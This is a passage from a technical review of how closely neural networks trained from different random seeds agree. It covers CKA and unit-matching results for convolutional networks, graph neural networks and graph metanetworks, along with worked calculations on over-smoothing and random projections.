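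*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) found the same result in five ResNet-18 networks. Each layer was most similar to its counterpart in the other networks, both with standard CKA and with a version that corrects for similarities among the inputs themselves.

Each layer is matched to the layer of the other network with which it scores highest. If layer 5 of one network scores 0.6 with layer 5 of another and 0.5 with layers 4 and 6, the match is correct, even though 0.6 may not be a high score. Correct matches therefore show that the networks process images in a similar sequence of stages, but not that corresponding stages are nearly the same.

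### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

Mehrer and colleagues isolated the effect of initialization more carefully than most studies by training ten networks of each of two designs on CIFAR-10 and varying only the starting weights. Every network trained on the same images in the same order, and the main experiments used no dropout. All-CNN-C, which has nine convolutional layers, reached accuracies of 84.4 to 85.9 percent, and All-CNN-7, which has seven, reached 77.6 to 78.95 percent.

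They then showed each network the same 1,000 test images, 100 from each class, and computed representational consistency for all 45 pairs of networks in each design. With correlation distance, consistency was high in the first layer and fell with depth, to 44 percent in All-CNN-C and 71 percent in All-CNN-7. The lowest value for All-CNN-C came from its last convolutional layer, which has only ten channels, one for each class. Consistency also fell considerably with depth when they used Euclidean distance, cosine distance or differences in the overall strength of the activations.

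Mehrer and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves with the same classes but no images in common. They trained five networks on each half and compared pairs that had started from the same weights. Replacing all the training images reduced consistency about as much as changing only the starting weights had. The comparison is approximate, since each of these networks had only half the usual number of images and there were only five pairs.

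They also trained ten AlexNet networks on ImageNet, with an average accuracy of 58.1 percent. Consistency fell to a minimum of 62 percent in fc6, the first fully connected layer, then rose to 84 percent in the penultimate layer. Wang and colleagues attributed high agreement near the output to high accuracy, and suggested that a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet had not shown it because its accuracy was relatively low. The AlexNet result suggests that agreement, at least as measured by representational consistency, can rise again near the output even when accuracy is modest.

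Most of the difference lay in how images were arranged within each class, while the average positions of the classes agreed much better.

### Why early layers agree

First-layer filters have few weights, which limits how much they can differ. In All-CNN-C, a first-layer filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colors, so it has 27 weights, while a second-layer filter has 3 × 3 × 96 = 864. Before the nonlinear function, every first-layer activation is a weighted sum of the same 27 pixel values, plus a constant. Any 27 linearly independent filters are enough to recover those values. Since the layer has 96 filters, linear regression could in principle predict one network's first layer perfectly from another's at this stage, even if neither network had been trained. The nonlinear function makes the relationship inexact, but much of the shared information remains.

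Measurements support this explanation. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) found that the first layer of a trained network stayed similar, by CKA, to that of a network with random weights, even when those weights came from an unrelated initialization.

Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 had early layers similar to those of networks trained on CIFAR-100, but that both were much less similar to untrained networks. Agreement between trained networks in these layers therefore reflects what they learned from natural images as well as the limits of small filters.

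### ResNets and VGGs under three measures

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether the decline with depth depends on the measure. They trained two networks each of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 on ImageNet and repeated the analysis on CIFAR-100. Unlike in Mehrer and colleagues' experiment, each seed changed the order of the training images as well as the starting weights, so the results show the effect of a typical change of seed rather than of initialization alone.

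Agreement was highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth, whether the networks were compared using linear regression, Procrustes alignment or permutation alignment. The pattern was the same in ResNet50 networks trained without class labels. Using a random pixel instead of the center pixel, or rank correlation instead of ordinary correlation, hardly changed the results. The main weakness of the design is that it included only one pair of networks per architecture. The error bars show how much the scores varied with the choice of images, but not how much they would vary with another pair of seeds.

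Linear regression scored only slightly higher than Procrustes alignment, even though it can also stretch some directions more than others. Kapoor and colleagues therefore concluded that rotations account for most of the variation between seeds. In deeper layers, however, both scores were well below 1, so no rotation or other linear transformation could remove all of the difference.

### Shared axes

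Permutation alignment scored lowest of the three, but clearly above chance. Kapoor and colleagues also ran the random-rotation test for shared axes, described above for ResNet18, on the other networks. The table lists the lowest and highest scores among the convolutional layers of each ImageNet network.

| Network | Original axes | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
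| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

Rotation lowered the score in every ImageNet layer, though the size of the drop varied widely. The drops were smaller on CIFAR-100, where at least one layer of ResNet50 scored slightly higher after rotation. Units therefore matched better than random directions would, but in the least aligned layers, which scored 0.2 or 0.3, most of the units' behavior remained unmatched.

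Kapoor and colleagues suggest that ReLU may be partly responsible for shared axes, because it makes every activation zero or positive. Suppose a rotation or reflection Q turns every list of non-negative activations into another non-negative list.

1. Apply Q to a list in which one unit has activation 1 and all the others have 0. The result is one column of Q, so every column must be non-negative.
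2. The columns of Q are at right angles, so the dot product of any two is zero. Two non-negative columns can satisfy this only if they never have positive entries in the same row.
3. Q has as many rows as columns, so each column has exactly one positive entry. Each column also has length 1, so that entry is 1.

Q therefore only reorders the units. However, real activations do not include every possible list of non-negative values, so other rotations may also keep all the real activations non-negative. The argument also explains why a network's axes are not arbitrary, but not why two seeds should lead to the same axes.

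Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, examined these two questions separately. In a convolutional network with 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, they rotated the first layer's values before the nonlinear function, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then repeated this for each later layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations. The error rose about as much as if the rotated layers had kept random, untrained weights, so a network cannot use just any set of axes.

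Brown and colleagues found no single set of axes shared across seeds. In ResNet20 networks, the average correlation between matched units stayed far below 1, and at all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. Kapoor and colleagues instead found higher permutation scores after training. The studies used different designs and datasets, and no experiment has yet isolated which difference explains the conflicting results. Together, they support the claim that some trained networks partly share axes, but not that training generally makes units more alike.

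Some of the mismatch in later layers may come from earlier ones. Brown and colleagues trained a second network with its early layers copied from the first and frozen, while the remaining layers started from new random weights. In ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, freezing two blocks considerably raised the average unit correlation. That average may include the frozen layers, which would raise it because they are identical in both networks. However, freezing also reduced the error when the researchers joined the early layers of one network directly to the later layers of the other, which suggests that the later layers had become more compatible too.

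### Unfamiliar images

All these scores depend on the test images. Kapoor and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, images with added noise and photographs with the texture of another object. Measured by Procrustes alignment, early layers agreed about as well on these images as on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but later layers agreed less.

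Networks agreed more on the image sets that they classified more accurately. This relationship was weak in early layers and grew stronger with depth. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that early layers detect edges and textures, which remain much the same in altered images, while later layers depend on features specific to the training task. Alternatively, some alterations may remove information that the later layers need. The correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations or show that disagreement causes the errors, but it does mean that high agreement on familiar photographs may not hold for unusual inputs.

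### The effect of width

Several studies found that wider networks agree more across seeds. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) compared groups of convolutional networks of different widths and found that wider networks reached much more similar solutions, as measured by a form of CCA. The comparison used 128 randomly chosen filters from the final layer at every width, so the number of filters compared cannot explain the trend. Across pairs of networks, the CCA distance had a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy. Greater width can improve both accuracy and agreement, so this correlation does not show that agreement makes a network more accurate.

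Kornblith and colleagues found the same trend with linear CKA. Scores approached 1 as layers became wider, and early layers plateaued at smaller widths than later ones. They used the standard CKA formula, which is biased upward for wide layers, so this bias could explain part of the increase. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the CCA distances show the same trend.

With single-unit matching, however, Brown and colleagues found that widening ResNet20 by factors of up to 32 hardly changed the average correlation between matched units.

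An untrained fully connected layer shows how width can raise CKA without producing matching units. If the layer has p units and unit u has weights w_u, the dot product between the layer's activation patterns for inputs i and j is

Kᵢⱼ = Σ_u φ(w_u · xᵢ) φ(w_u · xⱼ).

Dividing this by p gives an average over p independent random draws. As p grows, the average approaches the same value for every seed, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√p, so the CKA between two seeds approaches 1. A unit has a match in the other network only if that network drew nearly the same weights. With 100 random weights per unit, the closest of 1,000 units has a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with a given unit (1 means the same direction), and the closest of 32,000 has about 0.4. Training changes the weights, so the calculation doesn't prove anything about trained networks, but it shows that the CKA and unit-matching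 results are compatible.

Averaging weights can make wide networks look more alike than they are. Earlier studies matched the units of two networks, averaged the weights and found that the averaged network lost less accuracy when the networks were wider. Brown and colleagues showed that the drop in accuracy also shrank with width when they skipped the matching, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one. Much of the improvement therefore seems to occur because wide networks tolerate noise in their weights.

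Even by CKA, larger networks do not always agree more across seeds. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* found that very wide or very deep networks develop a "block structure," a long run of layers with almost the same representation. In smaller networks without this structure, comparisons across seeds showed the same pattern of similarity between layers as comparisons within one network. In the large networks, layers outside the block were still somewhat similar across seeds, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar. The trend toward greater agreement may therefore not continue once a network is large enough to develop a block.

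### Fully connected layers

Much of the available evidence on fully connected layers comes from the final layers of convolutional networks. In Mehrer and colleagues' AlexNet networks, the least consistent layer and the much more consistent penultimate layer were both fully connected. Full connectivity alone therefore does not determine how well a layer agrees across seeds, and the layer's position in the network also seems to matter.

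Researchers studying graph metanetworks, which take other networks' weights as input, reported CKA scores of 0.9 to 1 across seeds for small fully connected and convolutional networks. High agreement is therefore possible without convolution, but it may be lower in larger fully connected networks or under stricter measures.

The first layer of a fully connected network may also agree less across seeds. A fully connected unit that receives a 32 by 32 color image has 3,072 weights, compared with 27 in a 3 by 3 convolutional filter. A layer with a few hundred such units cannot preserve every direction of the input, so two seeds can produce layers that keep different information. Natural images vary mostly along far fewer directions, which should limit how much the layers differ, but the size of this effect in trained networks has to be measured.

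### How similar networks can look alike or different

All-CNN-C is the clearest example of how different conclusions about seeds can both be correct. Kornblith and colleagues trained networks based on this design on CIFAR-10 and showed that CKA finds corresponding layers across seeds. Mehrer and colleagues trained All-CNN-C itself on the same dataset and showed that different seeds produce substantial individual differences between networks.

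Mehrer and colleagues found that a late layer was often more similar to neighboring layers in its own network than to the same layer in another network. Kornblith and colleagues searched for a layer's best match only in the other network, so in their test a late layer can be matched to the right counterpart and still differ from it considerably.

The choice of score widens the apparent gap. For the last layer of All-CNN-C, Mehrer and colleagues' score rises from 0.44 to 0.86 on the same networks and images when it is computed with Euclidean distance and not squared. Measures as different as CKA and unit matching can disagree even more.

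Differences from earlier training can also persist through later training on the same data, even when accuracies nearly match. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports an experiment with 20 pairs of small convolutional networks. The two networks in each pair had different training histories, then went through the same further training for 10,000 updates. Their average accuracies ended at 98.6 and 98.5 percent, but their predictions still differed on 2.7 percent of examples, and a measure of the difference in two hidden layers remained clearly above zero. The experiment varied training history instead of the seed, so it does not measure agreement across seeds.

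Dong and colleagues showed that networks can also differ more than they do when only the seed changes. They trained a second network to classify images while pushing its penultimate layer toward a nonlinear transformation of the first network's. Linear regression then explained only 51 percent of the variance on CIFAR-10, compared with at least 63 percent for pairs that differed only in their random initial weights. Ordinary training thus produced more similar representations than the classification task required.

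## Graph neural networks and the number of message-passing steps

In the most detailed study so far, deeper graph neural networks agreed less across seeds, as deeper convolutional networks do. The deeper graph networks also classified less accurately, so depth itself may not be the cause. Depth also determines how far information can travel through the graph, because each layer usually carries out one message-passing step.

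### One message-passing step

A graph convolutional network (GCN) updates the features of node i as follows:

x′ᵢ = φ( Σⱼ xⱼW / √((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)) )

The sum runs over node i and its neighbors, dᵢ is the number of neighbors of node i, W is a matrix of learned weights, and φ is a nonlinear function, usually ReLU. The graph alone determines how much each node takes from each neighbor. A graph attention network (GAT) learns these proportions instead:

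x′ᵢ = φ( Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼW ), with Σⱼ αᵢⱼ = 1

A GAT computes each αᵢⱼ from the features of nodes i and j. In *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) write both the GCN and GAT updates as X′ = φ(ÂXW), where X has one row per node and Â contains the proportions. Two GCNs trained from different seeds on the same graph have the same Â, while two GATs can differ in both Â and W.

A GCN runs on a chain of three nodes, A–B–C, with one feature per node. The feature starts at 1 for A and 0 for B and C, and W is 1 in every layer.

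| Steps | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

A's feature needs two steps to reach C. After one step, C would still be 0 whatever value A had started with, so a one-layer network can't use A's feature to classify C. But more steps also make A and C harder to tell apart, because the difference between them halves with every step and is only 0.001 after ten.

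### Predictions across 50 initializations

Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022), in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, trained GCNs and GATs to classify nodes in seven datasets, including networks of scientific citations, co-authorships and Amazon products. For each dataset, they trained 50 networks that differed only in initialization and small variations in GPU arithmetic. These networks had two layers, and the second produced the class scores.

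Accuracy was nearly equal across the 50 networks, with a standard deviation between 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points. Individual predictions varied more. GCNs trained on the Amazon Computers dataset had an average accuracy of 81 percent, but pairs of them disagreed on an average of 10.5 percent of the test nodes. When one network misclassified a node, another gave that node a different label 33 percent of the time. This rate was the highest in the study, and the lowest was 6 percent, for GCNs on the citation network Pubmed.

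When a misclassified node gets a different label in a second run, the new label may also be wrong. The networks were about equally accurate, so about as many nodes must go from wrong to right between two runs as from right to wrong. On Amazon Computers, this was about 4 percent of all nodes in each direction. About 6 percent of all nodes were misclassified in the first run and got a different label in the second, so roughly two thirds of these were then correct and the rest were wrong in a different way.

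Klabunde and Lemmerich varied network width from 8 to 256 units and found that the predictions of wider networks disagreed less, even where accuracy did not improve.

### Hidden layers across seeds

To find out where the differences arose, Klabunde and Lemmerich trained networks with two to six layers and computed linear CKA between corresponding layers. The first layers were extremely similar. Scores generally fell toward the output, and they were lower in networks with more layers. Exceptions included GCNs on Amazon Computers, where similarity changed little or rose with depth. GCN predictions disagreed most on that dataset, so predictions can be unstable even when CKA does not fall from layer to layer.

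A smaller comparison also found low agreement after the first layer. Agbaje, Mitra and colleagues (*Enhancing Graph Neural Networks*, 2025) trained three-layer networks on CiteSeer, another citation network. Two GCNs with different initializations had CKA scores of 0.87, 0.18 and 0.63 in the three layers. For two GraphSAGE networks, which combine a node's features with a summary of its neighbors' features, the scores were 0.43, 0.21 and 0.19. A GCN and a GraphSAGE network scored 0.22, 0.08 and 0.05, so networks with the same architecture were more similar. This is weak evidence about depth, because there was only one pair of each kind and the GCN scores rose in the last layer. The researchers also averaged the activations in each layer before comparing them, so their scores may not be comparable with other CKA scores.

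Networks with low agreement may still process a graph in the same order of stages. In *RTD-Lite*, Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of graph network on Amazon Computers from different seeds and compared every layer of one network with every layer of another. Their measure tests whether two layers group the nodes into similar clusters. It rescales the distances between nodes in both layers, then finds the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the nodes in one layer. The score is how much this length shrinks when each distance is replaced by the smaller of the two layers' distances. By this measure, corresponding layers were the most similar in all four architectures. As with convolutional networks, such matches show only that the stages come in the same order.

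For the ReSi benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues trained ten GraphSAGE networks from different seeds on Flickr, a graph of about 89,000 images. Pairs with less similar last hidden layers tended to differ more in their class probabilities, with a correlation of 0.63 for Procrustes alignment, 0.58 for CKA and 0.42 for Jaccard similarity. The CKA correlation was about twice that for ResNet18 on images. CKA predicted differences in accuracy less well, with a correlation of 0.27.

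These correlations suggest that variation in hidden layers matters for what graph networks predict. But CKA did not do especially well on graphs in ReSi overall, so the fall with depth that Klabunde and Lemmerich found should be checked with other measures.

### Is depth the cause?

Klabunde and Lemmerich could not explain why later layers differed so much when the layers before them provided nearly identical representations. Part of the reason may be that CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance. In the earlier four-input example, CKA was 0.99 because the one direction that the networks shared had nine times the variance of the other. If the next layer in both networks tripled the second unit's activation, the two directions would have equal variance and CKA would fall to 0.50. Two layers with a CKA near 1 can therefore have small differences that later layers amplify. It is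 unknown whether this happened in the graph networks.

Poor training is another possible cause. The deeper networks lacked both residual connections, which add earlier features back to later ones, and normalization, which keeps activations at a stable scale. Their error rates rose with depth, which Klabunde and Lemmerich attributed to the missing techniques. Comparing the two-layer and six-layer networks therefore also means comparing well-trained networks with poorly trained ones.

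Lower accuracy does not seem to fully explain the disagreement. On Physics, a co-authorship network, adding layers did not reduce accuracy much, but disagreement between predictions rose almost fourfold. This result concerns predictions rather than hidden layers, so it is only indirect evidence that depth affects representations. Other parts of the design may also matter. For graph networks that take another network's weights as input, *On the Internal Representations of Graph Metanetworks* (2025) suggests that the input layers may be responsible.

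### What over-smoothing predicts

Repeated message passing can make the nodes of a graph hard to tell apart, as in the three-node chain. This is called over-smoothing, and researchers have long blamed it for the poor performance of deep graph networks. As the number of steps grows, the features of node i in a GCN approach √(dᵢ + 1) · c, where c is the same list of numbers for every node. In a GAT, the features of all nodes approach the same list.

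Park and colleagues summarize Oono and Suzuki's proof of how fast this happens in GCNs. Each layer multiplies the distance from the limiting pattern by at most sλ. Here λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of Â, which is 1/2 for the chain, and s is the largest factor by which any layer's weights can stretch a list of features. The proof guarantees smoothing only if sλ is below 1, so large enough weights could counteract the smoothing.

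Over-smoothing might seem a natural explanation for low agreement across seeds, but for GCNs it predicts the opposite. Let v be the column of values √(dᵢ + 1), one for each node. At the limit, the whole representation is X = vcᵀ. After centering, with ṽ for the centered column,

XXᵀ = ‖c‖² ṽṽᵀ.

The seed can change c, but this only multiplies the matrix by a constant, which cancels in the CKA formula. Any two seeds then have a CKA of exactly 1, as long as c is not zero and the nodes do not all have the same number of neighbors. The graph would produce this score regardless of what the networks had learned.

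GATs are harder to predict. If all nodes have identical features, centering leaves only zeros and CKA is undefined. When the features are nearly identical, CKA depends on the tiny differences that remain between nodes, which may vary with the attention each network has learned. Over-smoothing could therefore lower agreement between GATs, but the falling scores of GCNs need another explanation. Six layers may be too few for these limits to apply.

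The main problem in deep graph networks may be features shrinking toward zero rather than over-smoothing. Park and colleagues removed different operations from 128-layer GCNs and GATs. Message passing alone smoothed the features only slowly, whereas learned weights combined with ReLU made them shrink rapidly toward zero, even without message passing. Features near zero produce very weak training signals. The researchers attribute the shrinkage partly to the default weight initialization in PyTorch Geometric, a common software library. Klabunde and Lemmerich used the same library, so their deeper networks may have had this problem.

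The two explanations can both be true. *Backward Oversmoothing* (2025) shows that the error signals sent back through the layers during training can also become smoothed, which makes deep graph networks hard to train regardless of their final representations.

### Deeper networks that train well

A fairer test of depth would use networks that stay accurate as layers are added. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Residual connections provably mitigate oversmoothing in graph neural networks* that residual connections reduce or prevent over-smoothing for several broad families of weights. Park and colleagues combined residual connections with batch normalization and trained GCNs of up to 1,024 layers with stable accuracy.

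They averaged accuracy over ten runs but did not compare hidden layers between runs. The more recent *Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026) does not compare them either, but it reports that the average score on each of five large datasets changed by less than one point across three training seeds. No one seems to have compared deep residual graph networks layer by layer across seeds yet.

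Such a comparison would also have to check that the added layers do something useful. Sousa Gomes (2025), in *Enhancing representation learning with Graph Neural Networks*, found that the performance of deep graph networks often levels off or collapses, with layers that are noisy or redundant. Some networks behave like fully connected networks that ignore the graph. If a layer mostly copies its input, it will agree across seeds about as well as the layer before it, so a high score would not show that depth is harmless.

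### Random message-passing weights

Training may leave the weights in message-passing layers largely undetermined. Bui, Schönlieb and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Random Weights in Graph Neural Networks*, replaced these weights with random ones and often matched the accuracy of ordinary training. Their method has three parts:

1. An input layer, trained beforehand and then frozen, turns each node's features into a new list of a chosen length.
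2. Message-passing layers multiply each feature by its own random number between 0 and 1. The network draws new numbers every time it processes the graph, including during testing.
3. A trained classifier turns the result into a prediction.

On CiteSeer, this network classified 70.8 percent of nodes correctly, compared with 70.9 percent for a fully trained one. On ogbn-products, a much larger graph, the figures were 75.6 and 75.9 percent.

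In these layers, the random weight matrix W had to be diagonal, which means it rescales features without mixing them. With full random matrices, redrawn each time, accuracy fell to 45.9 percent on CiteSeer and 26.1 percent on ogbn-products. Bui and colleagues explain that if all the entries of a full matrix lie between 0 and 1, every new feature tends toward the same sum of the old ones, and the features become indistinguishable.

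The result shows that good accuracy on these tasks does not require one particular set of message-passing weights. If many settings work equally well, the training task gives different seeds little reason to reach the same one. But this does not mean that the representations must differ as much as the weights. Without residual connections, and with the same input layer, two draws of positive diagonal weights produce exactly the same columns apart from their scale:

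ReLU(ÂXD) = ReLU(ÂX)D,

where D is the diagonal matrix. Matching units by correlation would then give a perfect score. In the CiteSeer experiment, which used residual connections, each column still depended only on the corresponding column from the input layer, but combined its original and smoothed versions in random proportions. The random draws thus left much of the representation intact, and the frozen input layer supplied most of what the draws had in common. Networks that train their input layers from different seeds would not have this advantage.

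Ordinary training also reaches many different sets of weights. In *Unveiling Mode Connectivity in Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained GCNs on 12 graphs, varying factors such as initialization and data order, and looked for low-loss paths between the final weights. On Cora and CiteSeer, the loss rose only slightly along a straight line between two solutions. On other graphs, such as the co-authorship network Coauthor-CS, it rose sharply, but a simple curve usually avoided the rise, which shows that a continuous range of weights can perform about equally well. The graph affected these results much more than the choice of architecture. Two networks that compute the same function can still have high loss along the straight line between them if their units are in a different order.

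## Graph metanetworks and their projection layers

Graph metanetworks (GMNs) are graph neural networks that take a trained network's weights as input, with that network's units as nodes and its weights as edges. In *On the Internal Representations of Graph Metanetworks*, Yeom and Lee found that GMNs agreed far less across seeds than small fully connected and convolutional networks did. Yeom and Lee suspect that the gap comes from the projection layers, which turn each weight or bias into a long vector. A single random projection has too small an effect to explain the gap, but several random layers in a row could contribute to it.

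### From an image to a graph

An implicit neural representation (INR) is a small network that stores one image or three-dimensional shape. For an image, the network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs the brightness or three color values there. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the image, and the weights alone are then enough to redraw it. INRs have no fixed resolution.

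Yeom and Lee used a type of INR called SIREN, whose hidden units apply a sine function:

h = sin(ωWx + b),

where x is the input to the layer and ω a fixed constant. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, the INRs have layers of 2, 32, 32 and 1 units, as *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) describes. Each INR therefore has 1,120 weights and 65 biases, or 1,185 numbers for an image of 784 pixels.

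One image can have many different INRs. Reordering the hidden units leaves the image unchanged, and so does flipping the signs of a hidden unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights, because sin(−x) = −sin(x). *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023), the source of the MNIST INRs, also started every INR from its own random seed. Two almost identical digits can therefore have INRs with very different weights.

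This makes the weights hard to read as a plain list. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) reports that a fully connected network given such a list classified only 17.55 percent of MNIST INRs correctly, when guessing would give about 10 percent.

A GMN avoids the problem of order by treating the INR as a graph. An MNIST INR becomes 67 nodes, one per unit, and 1,120 edges, one per weight. Each node carries its unit's bias, except the two input nodes, which have no bias and carry the number 1. Learned vectors called positional encodings mark each node's layer. They also distinguish the horizontal coordinate from the vertical one, because swapping the two would change the image.

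### How ScaleGMN classifies an INR

Yeom and Lee used ScaleGMN, the design that Kalogeropoulos and colleagues introduced. Leaving out the positional encodings, it works as follows:

1. A projection layer turns each bias bᵢ into a vector bᵢv, and another turns each weight wᵢⱼ into a vector wᵢⱼg. The vectors v and g might have 128 entries each. Their starting values depend on the seed, and training then changes them.
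2. In each message-passing step, node i receives a message from the nodes j in the layer before it:

   mᵢ = Σⱼ (Ahⱼ) ⊙ (Beᵢⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the current vector of node j, eᵢⱼ is the vector of the edge, A and B are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.
3. The node combines the message with its own vector by taking a weighted sum of the two and multiplying it entry by entry by a nonlinear function of both.
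4. After the last step, a small fully connected network turns the node vectors into class scores.

The multiplication in the message accounts for the sign symmetry. Reversing the signs of the weights around hidden unit j reverses both hⱼ and eᵢⱼ, so their product stays the same. The nonlinear function in the update ignores sign, so a node's vector reverses when its unit's weights do and is otherwise unaffected.

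Input and output units have no such symmetry, so ScaleGMN gives their nodes their own functions, which are small nonlinear networks. This matters for the comparison across seeds because Yeom and Lee measured representations at the output nodes.

### Agreement across ten seeds

Yeom and Lee trained GMNs on INRs of images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. For comparison, they trained fully connected and convolutional networks on the images themselves. For each architecture and dataset, they used ten seeds, grouped the networks into five pairs, and averaged the pairs' CKA scores at every epoch (one pass through the training data).

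The image networks had four hidden layers, each with 128 units or channels for the two grayscale collections and 192 for CIFAR-10. The researchers averaged each convolutional channel over its positions. The GMNs passed messages for four steps, only in the direction from the INR's input to its output. For each INR, a GMN's representation after step k was the output node's vector, or the vectors of all three output nodes for color images.

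On MNIST, pairs of fully connected networks and pairs of convolutional networks kept CKA scores between 0.9 and 1. The GMNs scored much lower, and their representations did not converge during training. The range of scores varied considerably between datasets, so the MNIST figures do not apply to datasets of clothing or color photographs.

Each INR corresponds to one image, so CKA can also compare a GMN with an image network. Yeom and Lee found that GMNs represented the inputs differently from both kinds of image network, and that this affected some predictions. They show one example that GMNs from every seed classified correctly and the image networks always misclassified. One example is not enough to tell how common such cases are, but a difference that persists across seeds is not just random variation between runs.

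To make the comparison between architectures fairer, the researchers stopped training the image networks when they reached roughly the GMNs' accuracy. The table gives the average test accuracy in percent. Figures in brackets are for longer training, which the researchers used for the MNIST image networks when comparing seeds and predictions.

| Dataset | GMN | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
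| MNIST | 95.9 | 96.1 (98.7) | 96.1 (98.3) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 77.8 | 78.2 | 79.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.7 | 36.9 | 38.0 |

On MNIST, the image networks that agreed well across seeds were also more accurate than the GMNs. Better class separation can raise CKA, so it may explain part of the difference in agreement. The GMNs still classified about 96 percent of the digits correctly, so it is unlikely that they disagreed simply because they had failed to learn.

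### Why graph metanetworks might disagree

The projection explanation starts with v and g, which the seed sets. Before the GMN compares any two weights, it maps each one to a vector of perhaps 128 entries that points in a random direction. A different seed gives a different direction, and all later steps build on it. Training can change the directions, but the classification task doesn't require two networks to end up with the same ones.

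Another possible cause is that information needs several steps to reach the output node. The table shows which of an MNIST INR's 1,185 parameters can influence the output node's vector after each step.

| Steps | Newly included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the output unit's own bias | 1 |
| 1 | weights into the output unit, biases of the second hidden layer | 65 |
| 2 | weights between the hidden layers, biases of the first hidden layer | 1,121 |
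| 3 | weights from the two coordinates | 1,185 |

If the 64 weights that arrive last were all zero, the INR's output would not depend on the pixel's position, and the image would be a uniform gray square. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues proved that a ScaleGMN with sufficiently flexible functions can reproduce an INR's computation in as many steps as the INR has layers, which is three here. After step three, a four-step GMN has only one step left to work with information from all the weights. If two seeds have produced different representations by then, the differences may carry over into step four. ScaleGMN's residual connections make this easier.

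However, the convolutional networks agreed closely even though they also needed several layers to take in a whole image. Their first filters cover 7 by 7 pixels and move three pixels at a time, and the later filters cover 2 by 2 positions and move two at a time. A single activation can therefore depend on a square 7 pixels wide in the first layer, 10 in the second, 16 in the third and 28 in the fourth, which is the first to cover an entire MNIST digit.

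The parallel is imperfect because averaging a channel over its positions includes the whole image at every layer. But averaging separate patches is not the same as combining them within a unit, so having units that can combine the whole input only in late layers does not seem sufficient to cause low agreement.

### How much disagreement a projection can cause

A calculation not in the paper gives an idea of how much a projection can lower CKA. Suppose each input i supplies one number xᵢ, which the projection turns into xᵢv, where v is a random vector that depends on the seed. As in a fully over-smoothed GCN, changing the seed only multiplies K, the matrix of dot products between the projected inputs, by a constant, so CKA across seeds is exactly 1. More linear layers would not change this, because they would only replace v with another vector.

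Disagreement requires at least two numbers per input. If these are aᵢ and bᵢ, the network represents input i as aᵢu + bᵢv. Suppose that a and b are uncorrelated and have the same variance, and that u and v have length 1. The seed then matters only through the cosine of the angle between u and v. In terms of a and b, K is proportional to a 2 by 2 matrix with ones on the diagonal and the cosine in the other two places. With cosines r₁ and r₂ in the two networks, multiplying the matrices entry by entry and dividing as usual gives

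CKA = (1 + r₁r₂) / √((1 + r₁²)(1 + r₂²)).

For cosines of 0.5 and −0.5, CKA is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. But random vectors with 128 entries are usually much closer to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√128 = 0.09. For cosines of 0.09 and −0.09, CKA is about 0.98, and higher still when both have the same sign.

The output node is in roughly this situation after one step. In a simplified ScaleGMN that only adds messages to a node's own vector, the output node's vector holds two numbers along two directions. One is the node's own bias, and the other is the sum of the second hidden layer's biases, each multiplied by the weight from its neuron to the output.

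Projecting more numbers along independent random directions has a larger effect. For m uncorrelated numbers with equal variance and vectors with p entries, the expected score is roughly

CKA ≈ 1 / (1 + (m − 1)/p).

| Numbers per input | Approximate CKA for p = 128 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 33 | 0.80 |
| 129 | 0.50 |

This fits the projection explanation poorly, because a fully connected image network also starts with a random linear map, from 784 pixels to 128 units. If the pixels were uncorrelated and varied equally, two such layers would have a CKA of only about 0.14 before training and before the nonlinear function. Real pixels are strongly correlated, so the actual score must be much higher. Even so, random input weights can cause more disagreement between image networks than between layers that project one number at a time, yet the trained image networks agreed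 better.

### Stacked layers, nonlinear functions and training

A GMN applies many random maps in a row, and their effects add up. An ordinary random linear layer with p units adds about 1/p to the average squared cosine between two directions. A ScaleGMN message adds about 3/p, because it multiplies both directions by the same random vector, so a few entries count much more than the rest. With p = 128, two directions that start with a squared cosine of 1/128 would reach about 10/128 after three messages.

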